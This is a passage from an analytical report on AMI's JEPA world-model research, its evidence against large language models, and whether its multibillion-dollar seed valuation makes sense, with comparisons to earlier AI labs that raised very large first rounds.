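Meta's FAIR laboratory developed V-JEPA 2, and two of AMI's founders, LeCun and Michael Rabbat, co-wrote the paper. The team first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict the representations of hidden patches. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of the arm's movements. Robot data is scarce and expensive to collect, so learning mostly from ordinary video would be a large commercial advantage.

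The team then used the model to control arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, without any further training. The comparison was with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. These are the average success rates across the two laboratories:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
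| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory. Sixteen successes out of 20 could reflect a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. Even so, V-JEPA 2's advantage over Octo in handling cups is too large to be luck. Octo had also learned from over a million robot recordings, compared with V-JEPA 2's 23,000.

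The second comparison is more relevant to LeCun's argument because it tested V-JEPA 2 against a model that generates video. Assran and colleagues adapted Nvidia's Cosmos to the same robot data and used it for planning in one of the laboratories. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds and tested ten times as many candidate actions, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of the reaching tasks but never managed to pick up and place an object. The Meta team believed that nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, so specialists in that model might have got better results.

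V-JEPA 2 was still far from a useful product. An attempt to pick up and place an object took up to 18 actions, or nearly five minutes of planning. The model needed a picture of the goal, which is an awkward way to instruct a robot in a warehouse. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also gave it two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one near its destination, so people had done part of the planning. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Longer plans were harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

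Investors could therefore see that the method worked on real machines, needed little robot data, and planned faster than one competing generative model. They had no evidence that it would work reliably or on tasks with many steps.

### A proof that depends on the data

In late May 2026, LeCun and his collaborators released two preprints. Neither lists AMI as an affiliation, but Tech Times called them the first rigorous public signal of whether AMI's science was on track.

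In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) examine whether an encoder that meets the training target describes the world faithfully. They assume that a few hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, determine what the camera sees. They prove that an encoder with the lowest possible LeJEPA loss must recover those variables, up to a rotation. The proof requires the variables to be independent and to follow bell curves. They checked it with the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given.

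Let ρ, a number between 0 and 1, be the correlation between a hidden variable in one frame and the same variable in the next. If the encoder outputs the variable undistorted, its output also has a correlation of ρ between frames. If it distorts the variable, the squared part of the output has a correlation of only ρ², the cubed part ρ³, and so on. When ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. The training loss is lower when the outputs for neighbouring frames are more similar, so any distortion raises it.

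They also prove that, among worlds of the general type they study, the guarantee holds only when the variables follow bell curves. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the encoder recovered the joint angles with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, when the researchers drew the angles from bell curves. R² never exceeded 0.5 when they used recordings of the arm performing a task.

This is a problem for a company that hopes to sell to manufacturers, because recordings of machines at work probably look more like the second case. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through nearly random exploration, which would be expensive or dangerous with many industrial machines. The proof also covers only the description of a scene. A model still has to learn how actions change that scene, which a robot needs for planning.

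*DSReg* (2026) notes that the rotation can also make each number in the description a mixture of several real variables. An engineer who wanted to read off the temperature or the friction alone would then need something more. The rotation does no harm when a robot plans by measuring distances, because rotating a map doesn't change the distance between two towns.

### How easily the models fail

The other May preprint, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping group. It provides common software and tests for world models, and compares several of them on Push-T, a simulated task in which the model has to push a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns with SIGReg, succeeded 94% of the time under familiar conditions. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 84% for a method that simply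 imitates expert recordings.

The researchers then changed the appearance of the Push-T scene. This was a separate, harder test, so success rates were lower even before the changes.

| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
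| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWorldModel succeeded nearly 90% less often when the background colour was changed, even though the colour has no effect on how the block moves. A JEPA should in principle learn to ignore irrelevant details, but these models had evidently learned to rely on some of them. DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder trained on a large collection of ordinary images, had a smaller proportional drop in its success rate, but that rate was much lower to begin with.

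These are very small models. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and learns in a few hours on a single graphics chip, so training on more varied scenes might fix much of the problem. Maes and colleagues suggest that better designs and larger scale may both be necessary. AMI's investors have supplied plenty of money for larger scale. LeCun deserves credit for co-authoring a paper whose results are so unflattering to his own approach.

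### Longer plans and larger models

Two papers from October 2026 address the other main weaknesses, short plans and small scale. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses planning, and all five of its authors list AMI as an affiliation. The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory* notes that most earlier research by AMI's staff still had ties to previous employers such as Meta.

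H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs. Each step at a higher level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level makes a rough plan for reaching the goal, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the next level down. This continues down to the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements. A person crossing a city similarly chooses a route before thinking about individual footsteps. H-JEPA produces its own intermediate goals, which people had to supply as pictures for V-JEPA 2.

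The largest gain came in a simulation where a four-legged "ant" has to find its way through a maze. A single-level model succeeded 18% of the time, while a three-level model succeeded 73% of the time and used less computing. The higher levels retained the ant's position but lost the details of its legs, as LeCun's theory predicts. Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63%.

The results were weaker in simulations of handling objects, which might matter most to AMI's potential customers. The higher levels discarded little detail there, because fast and slow changes were harder to separate. The three-level model also did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings are short and it could use only 58% of the training data. The team tested the method on recordings of real robots but did not use it to control one.

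Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of scale in *RoboJEPA* by training predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power, so they could forecast how good a larger model would be before training it. Planning also improved. In one set of simulations, only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve tasks that involved handling objects. On a real arm, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

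This doesn't necessarily contradict the May preprint *stable-worldmodel*, which found that prediction error is a poor guide to whether a plan will succeed. The preprint compares individual plans by one model, while RoboJEPA compares models of different sizes. A better predictor can succeed more often overall even if its error on a particular attempt doesn't reliably indicate the result.

RoboJEPA is good news for AMI's investors because it suggests that spending more on computing will produce better world models. However, AMI did not make it, although the French Tech Journal presents it as part of AMI's research. The paper lists its authors' affiliations as Meta's FAIR, the Mila institute in Montreal and two others in Montreal. Meta has therefore continued to develop JEPA without LeCun, and it has released the trained models for anyone to use. Since AMI doesn't have exclusive use of the method,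 its advantage must come from its people and their future work.

People connected to AMI are also trying JEPA outside robotics. The French Tech Journal lists a paper by Balestriero that applies it to financial data. The journal describes him as an AMI researcher, although he hasn't announced a job there. Another paper tests JEPA models on self-driving.

### Rival ways to build a world model

Many of AMI's competitors build models that generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie, Tencent's HunyuanWorld and Nvidia's Cosmos produce video or interactive scenes, and Dreamer 4 trains an agent inside a generated version of a game such as Minecraft. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, focuses on space and geometry, while the start-up Overworld makes worlds for video games, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).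 Generated scenes are easier to sell as entertainment, and people can see at once when they go wrong. A JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, which people can't watch but which take less computing power to produce. Nvidia makes Cosmos but has also invested in AMI.

The term "world model" covers all of these, which makes claims about the field hard to compare. Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". 蒋 (2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the term has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks, and that researchers don't yet know whether an internal model of physics would produce general intelligence.

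### Are large language models a dead end?

LeCun's case for AMI includes criticism of its competitors' approach. He told MIT Technology Review that expecting LLMs to reach human-level intelligence through scale was an "illusion, or delusion." He complains that they can't predict the results of their actions and, according to Tech Times, also argues that they can't truly reason or plan.

The part about reasoning now looks wrong. In November 2026, AI helped mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. A long proof requires a lot of reasoning and planning, in any ordinary sense of those words.

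Results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more direct challenge. In this test, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting and watching what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in March that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A model probably couldn't do this without predicting, in some form, what its actions will lead to.

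LLMs have also improved at questions about space. Mitchell says that they often make mistakes with maps and physical scenes, and 蒋 supports this with a 2024 study in which a model trained on New York taxi directions gave sensible routes but struggled with detours. That evidence is now old. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 90% on both spatial and visual questions by a measure that rewards only consistent success. Its spatial score fell to 72% when it spent little effort on reasoning, so its grasp of space seems to depend partly on reasoning at length.

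LeCun's defenders can reply that none of this measures skill in the physical world. A proof consists of symbols, and the ARC games run on a computer, where mistakes cause no physical damage. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, because that involves geometry, the motion of the hand and contact with the cup. A robot must also react quickly, which is difficult for a model that does better the longer it reasons. LeCun and Balestriero also say, in a study they posted on 29 October, that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (reported in Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*).

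This reply is reasonable, but it supports a narrower claim than the one LeCun made. LLMs may well be a poor way to control a robot even if they go on to outperform people at most work done on a computer. The reply also depends on JEPA being better at controlling robots than the alternatives, and there is still little evidence that it is. Meta's 2025 comparison used Octo and Cosmos, which are no longer the strongest competitors, and V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to choose each movement.

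AMI could succeed even if LeCun is wrong about LLMs, because manufacturers would pay for a model that predicts their machines' behaviour better or more cheaply than a chatbot can. The two technologies also work together. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to an LLM, the combination scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. That was among the best results for a model of its size.

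## Why would investors value a lab without a product at billions?

The technology analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, concludes that investors paid mainly for scientific credibility and "long-term option value", the chance of a large profit if the research works. They could not base the price on sales or exclusive technology, because AMI had no sales and its main method was public. To justify a $4.53 billion valuation, the chance of a large profit has to be far higher than the record of earlier start-ups suggests. Some backers could accept worse odds because they also stood to gain customers or technology.

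### A few companies earn most of the money

Most venture investments lose money. A fund that puts equal sums into ten companies triples its money if nine fail and the tenth returns thirty times what the fund paid. Investors therefore care a great deal about how large a success could be, even an unlikely one.

Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* applies this reasoning to researcher-led labs. It argues that most will never catch up with the leaders, but "the one that does may justify the entire portfolio". Its examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as small groups of researchers and now have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. Radical has an interest in making this case, since it invests in such labs and ends the article by inviting founders to get in touch. But the examples are real, and even a critic, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, accepts them. His article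 *The Virgin Unicorns* notes that OpenAI had no consumer product for seven years and then went from no revenue to more than $10 billion in three.

Venture funds also have to satisfy their own backers. OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60% of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Axios also reports that funds have been promising their backers "access" to such companies more than skill in picking them.

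The objection is that today's investors are paying far more than OpenAI's first backers did. Etzioni lists twelve labs without a general commercial product, including AMI, with a combined valuation of about $127 billion. If eleven fail and investors want ten times their money, the twelfth must be worth about $1.3 trillion. That test is harsh, because investors usually seek a tenfold return from one successful deal, not from a whole portfolio. To triple their money, they would need the winner to be worth $381 billion, or about $760 billion if later rounds halved their shares. Either valuation is possible but extremely rare.

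### What AMI would have to be worth

An investor who bought AMI shares at the post-money valuation of $4.53 billion would make ten times its money at a company value of $45.3 billion, if AMI never issued another share. A lab with no revenue will almost certainly issue more. If later rounds halve the investor's percentage of the company, the target doubles:

**Company value needed = 10 × $4.53 billion ÷ 0.5 = $90.6 billion**

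For example, $45.3 million bought 1% of AMI in March. If later rounds reduced that stake to 0.5%, it would be worth $453 million when the whole company was worth about $91 billion.

Suppose that every other outcome pays nothing and that the investor wants to triple its money on average. Reaching $91 billion would return ten times the investment, so the chance of reaching it must be 30% (10 × 0.3 = 3). Tripling money over ten years is a return of 11.6% a year, which is modest for such a risky investment.

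A 30% chance is very high by historical standards. Founder Collective's *$1B Funds Require Outcomes That Are Rarer Than You Think* counts roughly 100,000 venture-backed companies founded since 2000. Fewer than 100 were sold or went public at values above $10 billion, and about a dozen passed $100 billion. The comparison is unfair to AMI, though, because very few of those companies started with a Turing Award winner and a billion dollars.

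Companies with very large first rounds are a closer match. Pipeline Road's *Billion-Dollar Seeds Rarely Deliver Venture Returns, Data Shows* (2026) reports Bison Ventures' data on about 200 first rounds of at least $100 million from the past 15 years. Only about 40 of the companies (20%) have had an exit, and two (about 1% of the full set) returned at least ten times the first investors' money.

Two out of 40 is 5%. Some of the other 160 may still do well, and Pipeline Road expects OpenAI and Anthropic to double the number of big winners when they go public, but four out of 42 would still be under 10%. To expect a threefold return, AMI's investors had to believe its chances were at least three times as good as this group's.

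### Are the researchers worth the price?

Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, studied 119 researcher-led labs in a report that Founder Park translated into Chinese as *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide could credibly lead the training of a near-frontier model. Money can buy computing power but can't quickly produce another such person. When one of them leaves a large laboratory, investors bid to fund their next project, which Leonis compares to a public auction.

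Leonis also argues that a high valuation helps a lab hire. Large companies offer senior researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to stay, and a start-up has to compete mostly with shares. Half a percent of AMI was worth about $23 million on paper after the round. A company valued at $500 million would have to offer a 4.5% stake to match that.

Such an offer is less generous than it looks. Start-ups often pay staff in options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price reflects a $4.53 billion valuation and the company later sells for $4 billion, the options are worthless. A recruit who received options at a much lower price before the round could still make a large profit from the same sale.

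Scarcity also doesn't explain why investors should profit. If several funds want the same scientist, the scientist can raise the price until most of the investors' expected gain is gone. *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) finds a similar pattern in ordinary seed rounds, where founders seem to capture most of the value of a good reputation through a higher valuation. AMI's founders may have left investors more of that value than they had to, since they responded to heavy demand mainly by selling more shares.

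### Computing before revenue

An AI lab may have to buy computing power for years before it can build a product and learn whether anyone will pay for it, whereas a software company can build one for a few million dollars and find out within months. Radical Ventures says that computing typically takes well over half of a lab's spending, and that guaranteed multi-year access to it is now harder to get than money. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), who work for NEA, a venture firm that backs such labs, write in *The Neolab Wild West* that labs raise $50 million to $500 million before they have revenue, and that investors must be prepared to wait five to seven years for a commercial signal. AMI raised about twice the top of that funding range.

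But a lab's need for more money reduces its investors' return on any given success. Leonis illustrates this with two imaginary labs that both end up worth $100 billion. One is valued at $32 billion today and needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. The other is valued at $1 billion and needs only $300 million. The table adds AMI, with two assumptions about how much of their original percentage stake investors keep after later rounds.

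| Lab | Valuation when investors buy | Part of their stake that survives | Return if the lab reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonis's expensive lab | $32 billion | about 80% | 2.5 times |
| AMI, heavy dilution | $4.53 billion | 50% | 11 times |
| AMI, light dilution | $4.53 billion | 80% | 18 times |
| Leonis's cheap lab | $1 billion | about 87% | 87 times |

For a tenfold return, AMI would have to reach a value of $57 billion with light dilution, or $91 billion with heavier dilution. AMI's financial case therefore depends heavily on how much more money it needs to raise. Small JEPA models are cheap to train, but the better results on real robots came from much larger ones.

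### What if the idea fails but someone buys the team?

Yvonne Likomanova writes in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that some investors now see elite researchers as "an asset class in their own right". Even if a lab never finds a product, a large technology company might pay for its staff. With a liquidation preference, a sale at a fairly modest price could repay AMI's investors in full.

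This lowers the chance of a big success that investors need. Let r be the fraction of failures in which they get exactly their money back. The average return is then 10 × p from the successes plus r × (1 − p) from the failures. Setting this equal to 3 gives:

**p = (3 − r) ÷ (10 − r)**

| Failures that repay investors | Required chance of reaching $91 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Half | 26.3% |
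| All | 22.2% |

Even if AMI's investors were certain to get their money back, they would still need the company to have a more than one-in-five chance of reaching $91 billion. Repayment would spare them a loss, but they would have earned nothing after several years. The possibility of selling the team can therefore justify only a small part of AMI's price.

Repayment is also far from certain. Radical Ventures warns that there are few natural buyers and that most of the largest technology companies already have a partner lab. Some buyers hire the staff and license the technology without buying the company, which may leave shareholders with little. Likomanova acknowledges that early investors have historically done poorly when companies were bought for their staff. Researchers can also resign and work elsewhere. Later fundraising makes full repayment harder. If AMI raised another $2 billion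 on equal terms, a sale for $1.03 billion would repay investors only about a third of their money.

### Investors who want more than a profit on their shares

Strategic investors can also gain through their own businesses. A chip maker may sell the lab its chips, a weapons manufacturer may get new capabilities, and a cloud company may win a large customer. Leonis argues that they can therefore rationally pay more for the same shares than a venture fund would.

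If an investor expects extra business worth half its investment whether or not AMI succeeds, it needs 10 × p + 0.5 to equal 3, so the required chance of success, p, falls from 30% to 25%. A government fund might similarly count skilled jobs or a domestic AI industry as part of its return. Venture funds get none of these benefits, so they can't safely assume the price is right just because a strategic investor is willing to pay it.

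Another concern is that chip makers fund their own customers. Nvidia holds shares in 34 of Leonis's 119 labs, more than any venture firm, and in nine of Etzioni's twelve. Garfinkle (2026), in *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*, complains that AI companies are all "investing in and selling to one another".

Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in a lab that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $100 million of sales and owns part of the lab, and its only net cost is making the chips. The sales look like ordinary demand, but Nvidia supplied the money. If such labs could no longer raise funding, Nvidia would lose the sales and much of the value of its stakes in the labs at the same time.

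The criticism applies less to AMI's valuation than to the industry as a whole. None of the five investors that co-led AMI's round makes chips, and Nvidia was one of at least 67 investors. Nvidia's participation may have encouraged others to join, but there is no public evidence that it set the price.

### Do expensive seed rounds do better?

Billion-dollar seed rounds are too few and too recent to analyze statistically, so the research covers much smaller ones. In *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes*, Peter Walker (2026) used Carta's records of 5,700 start-ups that raised seed rounds between 2016 and 2020, and sorted them by valuation into four groups of 1,425.

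| Valuation at the seed round | Later reached $1 billion | Later reached 50 times the seed valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.8% | about 6% |
| Second quarter | 1.5% | about 6% |
| Third quarter | 2.6% | about 6% |
| Highest quarter | 5.6% | about 6% |

The most expensive start-ups were seven times as likely as the cheapest to reach $1 billion, but no more likely to multiply their value by 50. They reached $1 billion more often partly because they started closer to it. A company valued at $20 million has to grow fiftyfold to get there, while one valued at $5 million has to grow two-hundredfold. Investors in the expensive group picked stronger companies but paid higher prices for them. AMI was worth more than $1 billion from its first round, so only the last column is relevant to its investors, and 50 times its valuation would be $227 billion. Walker's figures use the highest valuation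 each company reached, and shareholders may never have sold at that valuation.

Othman found a similar result in more than 6,000 first rounds on AngelList, a fundraising platform, from 2015 to 2021. Of the companies in the most expensive tenth, 54.9% later sold shares at a price at least 10% higher, compared with 48.5% of the rest. But price had no clear relationship with returns of ten times or more. The most expensive tenth ranked fifth of the ten groups for such returns, and the cheapest ranked sixth.

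PitchBook had reported a much wider gap, with more than half of the most expensive start-ups reaching a Series A and fewer than 30% of the others. Othman thinks this wider gap is largely an illusion, because PitchBook often adds a company's seed round to its records only after the company becomes known. Start-ups that failed before then would be missing from its data. The explanation is plausible, though Othman consults for AngelList and the two measures of success aren't identical.

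Less evidence is available on the size of the round. Carta's *Founders Don't Raise a Small Seed Round If Going to Series A* looked at more than 4,000 American software start-ups and found that those raising under $2 million were less likely to reach a Series A within two years. However, its "large" category starts at $5 million, and AMI raised more than 200 times that.

In a randomised experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that early-stage investors responded more strongly to information about a start-up's team than about its commercial progress. This preference would help a company like AMI raise money, but it doesn't show that investors earn more by backing famous founders. Kerr and colleagues found no relationship between the scores one successful venture firm gave its deals when it invested and how those deals turned out. Etzioni's examples of celebrated founders who failed, including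 those of the headset maker Magic Leap and the video service Quibi, are too few and too selective to settle the question.

### Reputation and the fear of missing out

Only 16 of Leonis's 119 labs have disclosed any revenue, and even for those labs, revenue seems to explain little about the valuation. Leonis cites Mistral and the robotics company Skild AI, which were both valued at $14 billion at the time, although Mistral had annual recurring revenue of about $400 million and Skild AI had revenue of $30 million. For labs without sales, investors look at the founders' careers, the people they hire and the computing they have secured. They also look at how fast the valuation is rising, which is circular because investors' enthusiasm becomes a reason to pay more.

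Fear of missing the next OpenAI probably also raises these valuations. *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Forbes article in Chinese, reports that some funds that missed OpenAI and Anthropic would rather pay a high price than be left out again. Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student, had no conventional slide deck and no idea for a popular product when he sought money for a lab called Flapping Airplanes, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2026) reposted. The lab raised $180 million from Sequoia and others, according to Garfinkle.

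The same article shows how misleading a headline valuation can be. According to company filings, Ineffable Intelligence raised its seed money in two parts. Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million, and about a month later the company raised $1.1 billion at $4 billion pre-money.

The first $11 million bought a sixth of Ineffable, a stake that the larger second sale diluted to about 13%. Investors in the second sale bought 21.6%, so outside investors would own nearly 35% of the company if it issued no other shares. Ineffable therefore sold a considerably larger share of itself than AMI did. The average price investors paid across both sales implies a post-money valuation of about $3.2 billion, well below the advertised $5.1 billion.

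Brendan Foody, chief executive of the AI company Mercor, accuses founders of using such valuations to mislead employees and later investors. Shaun Maguire of Sequoia calls the criticism unfair and says the later investors chose to offer a far higher price than the early ones would have paid. Maguire has a point about professional investors, who can ask to see the terms. Employees who join after the announcement have a stronger complaint, because their options are priced closer to the headline figure. No published evidence suggests that AMI's round included a similar lower-priced first part.

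### Is "seed" the wrong word?

*Do Not Expect a 50M Seed Round* (Walker, 2025) reports that about 70% of seed rounds in the year to August 2025 were under $5 million. Companies usually raise sums like AMI's much later, if at all. In Carta's *100 Million Rounds Are Extraordinarily Rare for Most Startups* (2024), rounds of at least $100 million made up 0.5% of Series A deals but about 30% of deals at Series D or later. Series D investors can normally examine several years of sales, while AMI's investors could examine research papers and the founders' careers.

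Fortune's *The oxymoron of Mira Murati's reported $2 billion seed round* (2025) points out that such a new company has to become enormous to justify its price. AMI's investors would lose money on a $1 billion sale, from which an ordinary seed investor can do very well. Professionals who put in millions surely understood this, but newspaper readers and job applicants might reasonably take "seed" to mean a small, early bet.

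### Why one very large round can still make sense

Raising money in stages works best when there is a clear test between stages. A biotech company can raise enough for one clinical trial and return to investors with the result. Etzioni cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016, most of which had yet to sell a drug. Together, the companies created over $100 billion in net value for shareholders even though more than half failed, so lack of revenue alone is a poor reason to reject AMI. In Etzioni's view, the more serious difference is that biotech investors release money as results arrive, while AMI's investors supplied it in one round.

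Investing in stages can save a lot of money. If AMI's investors had paid a third of the $1.03 billion first, and the rest only after the research passed a test with a 40% chance of success, they would have spent about $618 million on average.

However, researchers don't agree on a test for world models that would predict commercial success the way a clinical trial does. A lab that has to impress investors every 18 months may also work on whatever makes a good demonstration and neglect harder problems. It could run out of money for reasons unrelated to its science. For example, if each new fundraising has a one-in-five chance of failing because markets have turned, a lab that raises money every 18 months has a 51% chance of completing the three further rounds it needs for a six-year research programme. A lab that raises three years' money at a time needs only one further round, so its chance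 is 80%.

A large round gives the lab time, but it also takes away the investors' best opportunity to stop funding it. TNW (2026) points out that LeCun could be right about the limits of LLMs but wrong about what should replace them, and AMI could spend years finding out.

How much the lack of a product matters depends on the investor. Leonis puts world models among the fields where research is expensive and sales come slowly, which include 60 of the 119 labs it covers. It compares these fields with projects that governments used to fund, such as the Apollo programme. Bezos Expeditions or the Mulliez family can wait for results, but a venture fund might have to sell its AMI shares before anyone knows whether the idea works.

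## How have earlier labs with very large first rounds fared?

Five AI labs that raised at least $220 million early on give some idea of what may await AMI's investors. Two have returned a profit to their investors. Two more rose steeply in reported value but have not paid their investors, and the fifth has no public later valuation. Four of the five lost at least one founder within two years. World Labs, which AMD bought for $8.2 billion in November 2026, is the most useful comparison because it also builds world models.

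Choosing labs by size and age, whatever became of them, avoids comparing AMI only with famous successes.

| Lab | First large funding | First product | Founders who left | Last reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI, California | $225 million, 2022 | Pi, May 2023 | Two of three, March 2024 | $4 billion, June 2023 |
| H Company, Paris | $220 million, May 2024 | Runner H, November 2024 | Three of five, August 2024 | Undisclosed |
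| Safe Superintelligence, California and Tel Aviv | $1 billion, September 2024 | None by the end of 2025 | One of three, June 2025 | $32 billion, April 2025 |
| World Labs, San Francisco | $230 million by September 2024 | Marble, November 2025 | None announced before the sale | $8.2 billion, September 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, San Francisco | $2 billion, July 2025 | Tinker, October 2025 | At least three by January 2026 | $12 billion, July 2025 |

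Reliable revenue figures are missing for all five, as they are for most of the labs in Leonis's survey.

### Inflection AI paid its investors and lost its team

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection first raised $225 million, then $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a reported valuation of $4 billion. Its chatbot, Pi, had come out the month before and was meant to be a sympathetic companion. By Inflection's count, about a million people used Pi every day, but the company didn't charge them for it.

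On 7 March 2024 Inflection announced a new language model, which Inflection said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40% of the training computation. Twelve days later, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, and most of the roughly 70 employees followed. Instead of buying the company, Microsoft paid about $650 million, according to press reports at the time, nearly all of it for a licence to use Inflection's models.

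According to the same reports, investors from 2022 got back about 1.5 times their money and those from 2023 about 1.1 times, and both groups kept their shares. If every investor had been paid at those rates, the total would have been roughly $1.77 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. Inflection must therefore also have returned a lot of unspent cash, or some investors received less. Microsoft and Nvidia, both shareholders, may have had other arrangements.

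This deal was close to the kind of team sale that some investors in researcher-led labs now count on. The investors reportedly lost nothing, but a 10% profit on the larger round does little to offset a fund's losses on other companies. Britain's competition authority later decided that hiring a team in this way could count as a merger. It cleared the deal in September 2024, but the next buyer can't be sure of the same result.

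What was left of Inflection got a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned from companionship to selling AI to businesses.

### H Company's founders fell out within three months

Like AMI, H Company is a Paris lab with founders from a famous research group. It announced a $220 million first round in May 2024. That August, three of its five founders, Daan Wierstra, Karl Tuyls and Julien Perolat, all previously at DeepMind, left over what the company called operational disagreements.

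H still had a product by November, an agent called Runner H that carries out tasks on websites. The company has since released Holo, a set of open models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In mid-2025, Gautier Cloix, who came from the software company Palantir, took over as chief executive from Charles Kantor, one of the founders.

Outsiders cannot calculate what H's investors have earned, because more than half of the $220 million was reportedly a convertible note, and neither its conversion terms nor a later share price is public. Mistral started in the same city with about half as much as H and was worth €21.3 billion by September 2026, so the size of a first round may be a poor guide to how a lab will fare.

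### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines rose on paper

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Seven months after its $1 billion first round, the company raised a reported $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross left in June 2025 and joined Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever took over as chief executive.

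If no other shares are issued in between, an early investor's gain on paper is:

**Gain = new pre-money valuation ÷ old post-money valuation**

Safe Superintelligence's first investors bought at a post-money valuation of about $5 billion. At the later $32 billion valuation, their shares were worth about six times what they had paid if that figure included the $2 billion of new investment, or 6.4 times if it didn't. The company had published almost nothing about its research by then, so the later investors were judging much the same evidence as the first, mainly Sutskever's reputation.

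Thinking Machines has produced more but also lost more people. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, six months after the $2 billion round. Thinking Machines' founder, Mira Murati, has a deciding vote on the board, and founding shareholders have 100 times the votes of ordinary ones, far more than AMI's ten-vote shares provide. These powers protect founders against investors but don't prevent co-founders from resigning.

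The company's first product, Tinker, came out eleven weeks after the round and lets customers adapt other developers' open models to their own needs. The company released its own language model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, exactly a year after news of the funding. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Reviewers ranked it first among open models from outside China, but behind the best Chinese ones. Its architecture came from DeepSeek-V3 and some of its training data from the output of Kimi K2.5, both Chinese models. A smaller version followed two weeks later, and Inkling 2 Mini, which runs on laptops, came out in November.

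With $2 billion and a depleted founding team, the lab produced a competitive model in a year by building on methods already known to work, whereas AMI's method is much less proven.

The departures don't seem to have deterred investors. According to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, the company has discussed raising at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel, an existing shareholder, in talks to lead. As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the round had closed, so $12 billion remains the company's last established valuation.

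At a $40 billion valuation, the first investors' shares would be worth up to 3.3 times what they paid. The actual figure would be lower because Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount in March 2026 and presumably received shares in return. Albania, where Murati was born, had to amend its national budget to invest $10 million in the first round. Its stake would be worth up to $33 million, but the government couldn't spend any of the gain without selling shares.

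The new investors would pay $1 billion for only 2.4% of the company, and the price a few buyers agree to pay for such a small stake is an unreliable basis for valuing the rest.

### World Labs, from $230 million to a sale

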